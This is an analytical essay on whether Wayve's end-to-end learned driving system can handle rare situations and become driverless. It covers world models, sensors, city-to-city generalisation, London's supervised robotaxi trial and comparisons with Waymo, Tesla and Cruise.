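Kendall agrees with much of this. "You're never going to see every experience in your training data," he told Sequoia, so the car must be able to reason about things it has not seen. He gave an example from a drive that day, when a road worker was unrolling a carpet beside a pedestrian crossing and the car had to judge whether the worker was about to step out. Kendall also said that just scaling up Wayve's current approach would eventually produce a car that could drive anywhere, but that with unlimited data the network would be little more than a lookup table. He called that neither economically nor technically feasible.

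Kendall and Mobileye agree that no company can collect data on every rare situation, but they disagree about whether a network can learn concepts general enough to handle the ones missing from its data. In Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, Kendall says that no known technology is better than deep learning at handling unfamiliar situations. Even if that is true, deep learning might still not be good enough for a driverless car.

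Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argues that pre-programmed systems handle rare situations worse. He told Reuters, in the July 2026 story carried by Claims Journal, that their safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations their programmers did not predict. He said human drivers stay safe because they "adapt conservatively when they do not know what comes next."

Kendall's argument works well against rules about particular categories, such as parked vans and queuing vans, but less well against broad rules. A rule against driving into any solid object covers a ladder that no programmer imagined, provided the sensors detect it. A learned system also will not automatically become cautious in an unfamiliar situation. It must first detect the unfamiliarity, and a network that has learned a shortcut may give a wrong output with high confidence. Kendall has seen Wayve's car slow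 down in London fog, which is encouraging, but fog is common enough to appear in the training data.

The same problem affects remote assistance, in which a car asks a distant human for help. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls it the "unlikely hero" of rare situations, but a car that doesn't realise it is confused may never ask.

### World models and extra sensors

Wayve's main tool for filling gaps in the data is a world model, a learned model that takes a scene and an action by the car and predicts what the cameras would see next. Engineers can alter the scene, for instance by making a cyclist swerve, and let the driving network respond. They can repeat the event as often as they like without putting anyone in danger.

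Wayve put its first world model on the road in 2018. According to Kendall, it had 100,000 parameters, the adjustable settings of a network, and simulated a 30-by-3-pixel image of the road. Wayve used it as an internal simulator in which the driving system could learn by trial and error. The model's successors, called GAIA, generate video from several cameras at once. GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters and can produce dangerous "what-if" scenarios for testing, according to EVMagz. Ingenia reports that GAIA generates events such as near-collisions and sudden cut-ins, which are too rare or dangerous to record in large numbers.

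Kendall says that world models recombine and magnify real data rather than replace it. This suits the corner cases he describes, in which several unusual things happen together. If the recordings include fog and, separately, a cyclist riding the wrong way, the model may be able to generate a convincing scene with both. World models could also answer Mobileye's point about tractors, because a network that predicts the whole scene has to learn about the tractor on the verge, even though it has no effect on the steering.

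But a world model also learns from recordings, so it can also be wrong about rare situations. If its recordings include little black ice, it may generate a car that grips the road when a real one would slide. The driving network could then learn the wrong behavior or pass a test it should have failed. Even a realistic video doesn't include the correct response, so engineers still need a human demonstration or a scoring rule to identify the best action.

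Extra sensors address other rare situations. Kendall told Sequoia that cameras alone can work for driver assistance and can bring a driverless car up to human level. He wants to exceed that level, and says preventing some accidents requires more than vision. He therefore favours cameras and radar all round the car and a lidar at the front, which he says cost under $2,000 together. Tesla, by contrast, relies on cameras.

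Radar may detect a stopped car through thick fog, but it won't show whether the road worker with the carpet is about to step out. Mobileye's formula multiplies failure rates together, so adding a sensor reduces the risk that much only if the failures stay largely independent. Mobileye tries to keep them independent by having one system propose a path, a second evaluate it and a third supply a fallback. When one network combines all the sensors, a single learned mistake can make it ignore a correct radar reading.

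### What 500 cities can show

Wayve's best-known evidence for generalisation is its driving in more than 500 cities. In a February 2026 announcement published by the pension fund OTPP, Wayve called this driving "zero-shot", meaning that it did not fine-tune the model for each city beforehand. The model may still have been trained on data from those cities.

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the company had no prior data from 14% of the first 90 cities, or about 13, and only sparse data from outside partners for another 47%. A single model drove in all 90 without retraining, which is evidence that it did not depend on memorised streets.

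However, a new city does not necessarily present new kinds of situations. *Driving Change*, a set of Wayve slides (Fabris, 2025), lists Minato in Japan among the places with no data. This is presumably the ward of central Tokyo, and Wayve's own fleet collects data elsewhere in Tokyo. Even in a truly unfamiliar town, most driving involves lanes, junctions and parked cars.

The 90-city tour had logged more than 10,000 hours, all supervised. In that time, a car has only about a one-in-ten chance of meeting a situation that occurs once in 100,000 hours. By the rule used earlier for deaths, 10,000 hours without a serious failure would show only that such failures happen less often than about once in 3,300 hours. Mobileye's target is an interval 3,000 times longer. In its report of the tour, Wayve does not say how often the safety drivers had to take over, so the report does not establish even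 the 3,300-hour figure.

An outside engineer's test ride has the same limitation. *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025) describes a Wayve car slowing early for an oncoming van in a narrow German street and turning without forcing the van to brake hard. Dickmann, a consultant with more than 20 years' experience in radar and automated driving, arrived sceptical and left cautiously optimistic. But he met no heavy rain, snow or low sun that morning, and he said he had no time to explore the role of simulation in covering rare events.

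Wayve's move from Britain to the United States is a better measure of how much new data the system needs. Kendall told Sequoia that it took hundreds of hours of data to come within 10 percent of Wayve's best performance. James (2025), in *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, puts the figure at 500 hours, collected over eight weeks. That is very little for a country where the signs and traffic laws are different and cars drive on the other side of the road.

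The same test also shows how much worse the car drove before it had that data. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of American driving and 40-fold after 500. If those figures share a starting point, the car arrived with about one fortieth of the performance it later reached. It recovered because American roads supplied plenty of new examples, which a rare situation would not. Wayve's first results in Germany were three times better than its first in the United States, which suggests that varied data helps with the next country. Part of the improvement may simply reflect that the model had by then learned to drive on the right.

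None of these results measures rare, severe failures. An average score can come within 10 percent of the best while barely reflecting such failures. Over 500 hours, a car that always crashes in a once-in-100,000-hours situation would probably score the same as one that never does, because neither would encounter it. A more direct test would be to remove every example of one kind of hazard, such as fallen loads, from the training data and then see how the car handles that hazard on a test track. Publishing the hours between serious interventions for successive versions would also show whether reliability is still improving or leveling off.

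When Sequoia's interviewer asked Kendall whether there were corner cases that were hard for Wayve's cars, he replied, "There are loads." He could not name a typical one because each is so rare. During supervised driving, the safety driver should take over in the worst of them, so Wayve has to use simulation to work out what the car would have done alone.

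## Slow progress toward driving without a human

Wayve was nine years old when it began carrying Uber passengers in London on 3 September 2026, and every car had a safety driver. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, by Waymo's count. The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* said Waymo had driverless services in 14 American cities, and it called the London launch "a generation behind".

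The simplest objection to Kendall's approach is that he said one learned network would overtake the older systems, but it hasn't yet driven without a human, which Waymo's cars do every day. Waymo took more than a decade to develop its system, according to Claims Journal, so Wayve's nine years is not unusually slow. But Kendall expected learning to be quicker than building by hand, and Wayve started with better computers and more published research than Waymo had in its early years.

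### Why the London cars have drivers

A car may have a safety driver because the law requires one, because the company chose to start that way, or because the technology is not ready. There is evidence for each reason in London.

The law requires a licensed driver to sit at the wheel of Wayve's cars and stay legally responsible for the whole journey, because Transport for London (TfL) licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category that covers ordinary minicabs. TfL approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, counted 12 at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other drivers.

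However, Uber and Wayve could have applied for an Automated Passenger Services permit, which Britain has offered since 15 May 2026 and which allows trials with or without a safety driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported that no operator in London had completed even the first stage by early September. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, reported on 15 October that none of the three prospective operators had formally applied. The three were Waymo, Wayve with Uber, and the Lyft-owned app Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu.

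The permit is not easy to get. The car itself needs regulatory approval, and under the official guidance companies should expect long discussions with several agencies before they apply, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The national government issues the permit, but TfL must consent. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide but has not given a date, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

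Politics has slowed progress further. Wright describes Keir Starmer's government as enthusiastic about robotaxis and Andy Burnham's team as uneasy about the pace. The Assembly's transport committee said it had not heard enough evidence to persuade it that London should welcome driverless services. Anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that TfL was to blame for withholding its guidelines. Kersley found the causes more complicated, citing infighting at TfL, a power struggle at City Hall and limits in the technology.

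The chair of the London Assembly's Transport Committee said in *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) that Uber and Wayve "had been clear" that they planned to start with a driver. In Ziady's June 2026 CNN report, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*, Kaity Fischer, Wayve's vice president of operations, said the company would start this way because supervised rides would let it build a safety case and give it "a strong track record" by the time it took the drivers out. She said there was no "strict" timeline for removing them.

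The fact that Wayve had not applied is weak evidence about its technology, because Waymo had not applied either, and Waymo plainly can run cars without drivers. But London's rules cannot explain why Wayve also uses human supervision elsewhere. Early in 2026, Kendall sat in the driver's seat while a Wayve car took a Reuters reporter around the San Francisco Bay Area, where Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Wayve's pilot with Uber and Nissan in Tokyo follows the same supervised model as London. London was also the first place where Wayve offered its system to the public, according to a statement by Kendall quoted in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026).

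The law explains why these 12 cars have drivers, but not why Wayve had no driverless service anywhere. Fischer's remark suggests that Wayve did not yet have the evidence to justify one, though the car may have been capable of it. To judge whether it was, an outsider would need to know how often Wayve's drivers take over, and why.

### What supervised miles can prove

To show with 95% confidence that its system has fewer than one serious failure per million miles, Wayve would need to drive about three million miles without a serious failure. This follows from the rule already used for deaths.

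A shorter record is much weaker evidence. A system that only just misses the target would, by luck, drive a million miles without a failure 37% of the time, but three million only 5% of the time. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million miles.

If each of the 15 approved cars drove 100 miles a day, the London trial would cover about 550,000 miles in its one year. At that rate, reaching three million miles would take five and a half years, with the software unchanged throughout. Wayve would also need evidence from other cities and from simulation.

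A less demanding target would be more realistic. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over about 270 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply that human drivers would have had roughly 1,025 such crashes, or one per 260,000 miles. Wayve would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it beat that rate. But Waymo's comparison comes from five American cities, and the London Assembly committee doubts that American results will apply to London's streets.

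The safety driver makes these calculations harder. Suppose drivers take over 30 times in three million miles. Counting every takeover as a failure gives a rate of one per 100,000 miles, ten times the limit, while counting none gives a rate of zero. The true rate is probably in between, because some takeovers will have prevented a crash and others will have happened because the driver was nervous or wanted to stop somewhere more convenient for the passenger. Engineers can replay each case in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, but the result can depend on one or two unusual cases, where simulators are least reliable.

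Wayve could avoid the argument by counting every takeover as a failure. If the system still met the target, the evidence would be strong, because any error in the count would make the car look worse than it was. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety professor at the University of Warwick, also values the supervised stage for the evidence it can produce. In the university's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, he adds that technology tested elsewhere "cannot simply be assumed to be ready for London".

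Even a strict count of takeovers is incomplete, because a driver does more than prevent crashes. If a car hesitates at a police cordon and the driver steers it out of the way, that counts as one takeover. Without the driver, the car might have blocked an ambulance for ten minutes while remote staff worked out what to do.

### Waymo's "false summit"

Waymo says in its August 2026 post that driving without a human reveals new situations that people or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". The police cordon is one such situation, and it is a good reason to treat supervised mileage with caution.

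But Waymo also says that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", and that only a purpose-built system can safely become driverless. It offers no comparison to support this, and it has an interest in the conclusion, since Tesla and Wayve are both taking the route it dismisses. Waymo itself tested with people in the driving seat before it removed them. Its argument shows that a company can't complete the difficult last stage with supervised driving alone, but not that a company starting from driver assistance will never complete it.

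Waymo's experience with driverless cars has not prevented problems on freeways. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, then stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from running driverless cars on its freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere and said the US 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

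Waymo's cars were still unreliable around freeway roadworks after more than 200 million driverless miles and a recall aimed at that problem. The validation layer did not prevent the incidents. This weakens the idea that Waymo has finished a task that Wayve has barely begun, though it does not make Wayve's system safer.

### Kendall's route through driver assistance

Kendall responds to the comparison by saying that rivals "brute-forced" their services in limited areas. He means that they removed the driver by spending heavily on maps and engineering for each place, which does little to make driverless service possible elsewhere. This reply was stronger when robotaxis ran in only two or three cities. Waymo's presence in 14 cities suggests that its method can spread, and it still carries passengers on more than half a million trips a week, even without using freeways.

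Kendall also argues that starting with driver assistance is a faster way to reach full autonomy. A carmaker can sell a supervised system long before anyone can show that it is safe without supervision. The sales bring in money, and the cars can send back recordings of unusual situations, which Wayve can use to improve the network. The same network could later drive while the human looks away, and eventually with no human at all.

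If 100,000 customers each drove 30 miles a day, they would cover three million miles daily and match Waymo's entire driverless total in about 90 days. Kendall told Reuters that he wants full self-driving to be possible for "any vehicle, any brand, and anywhere around the world". Wayve designs its software to work with many kinds of sensors and chips, so it doesn't have to build or own a fleet.

This plan has two weaknesses. Customers are not trained safety drivers and take over for many reasons, so their miles are more useful for finding problems than for proving safety. A car sold for driver assistance may also lack the lidar that Kendall wants for driverless operation, or the backup brakes and steering that a driverless car would need if the main ones failed. Wayve could then reuse much of the network, but it would need new safety evidence for the driverless car.

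Most of the agreements so far are for supervised driving. Nissan will use Wayve's software in the next version of ProPILOT, its driver-assistance system, with the Elgrand van due in Japan by March 2028. Mercedes-Benz, also an investor in Wayve, signed a production agreement in September 2026. Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*, reports that it covers assistance in cities and on motorways within two years, not autonomy. Other agreements are for robotaxis on Uber's network, including the supervised Tokyo pilot with Nissan and a plan, announced in June, for cars from Stellantis, the maker of Jeep.

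These contracts show that large carmakers, whose reputations are at stake, think the system is good enough to use with a driver supervising, but not that it is nearly good enough to drive without one. Kendall's argument depends on a large fleet of customers' cars that does not exist yet, so nobody can say whether such a fleet will speed up progress toward driverless cars.

### Forecasts and results

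Kendall's best-known forecast has no date. In 2022 he said that Wayve would take longer than its rivals to enter its first city but could then "scale everywhere". Wayve has been slow to start, as he predicted. His prediction about scaling remains untested, because he was comparing Wayve with Cruise, whose cars ran without drivers in its first city, and Wayve's cars still need them.

Cruise's history supports patience. The company was running cars with nobody inside when Kendall made that forecast. A year later, one of them dragged a pedestrian and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi service.

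Most of the London dates that slipped were set by people other than Kendall. Uber told the BBC it was "ready to go" with driverless taxis, but the government had moved its expected approval from 2026 to the second half of 2027, according to the BBC's *UK driverless cars coming in 2027*. In June 2025, ministers brought small pilots without safety drivers forward to spring 2026, a date TransportXtra attributed to the transport secretary. Wayve and Uber announced a Level 4 trial at the same time. Fortune (2025), however, reported that the London service would start in 2026 with a human in the driving seat and become driverless later.

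Only Fortune's version has held up. The permit scheme opened in mid-May, slightly late, but no driverless service followed. Uber's claim to be ready looks weaker because it and Wayve launched through the route that requires a driver. Fischer's forecast was also a little high. Three months before the launch, she expected "dozens, not hundreds" of cars, and there were 12.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla runs a small driverless service with its Cybercab, a two-seat car designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Since Tesla also uses end-to-end learning, the service is the best available evidence that this approach can work without a human driver. It also counts against Waymo's "false summit" argument, because Tesla developed its software for years as driver assistance.

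Tesla's result does not settle whether the design is safe enough. Waymo's executives said that an end-to-end car could not meet their standard at their scale, not that it could never drive alone, and a small service can run for a long time before a rare failure appears. For example, a hypothetical fleet of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 600 days to cover three million miles. If remote staff watch the cars closely and can stop them, the safety record partly reflects their work. The result also applies only partly to Wayve, because Tesla has a different network, uses only cameras, and has recordings from a huge number of customers' cars.

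Phil Koopman told Reuters in July 2026 that deploying driverless systems safely across the US would take at least a decade and "most likely demand new innovations". He regards Wayve's way of handling unusual situations as one of several that might succeed. His estimate is consistent with the existing services in 14 cities, because nationwide deployment would also have to cover icy rural roads and the freeways that Waymo has just left. If he is right, Wayve's lag of several years behind Waymo matters less than whether Wayve's cars keep getting more reliable.
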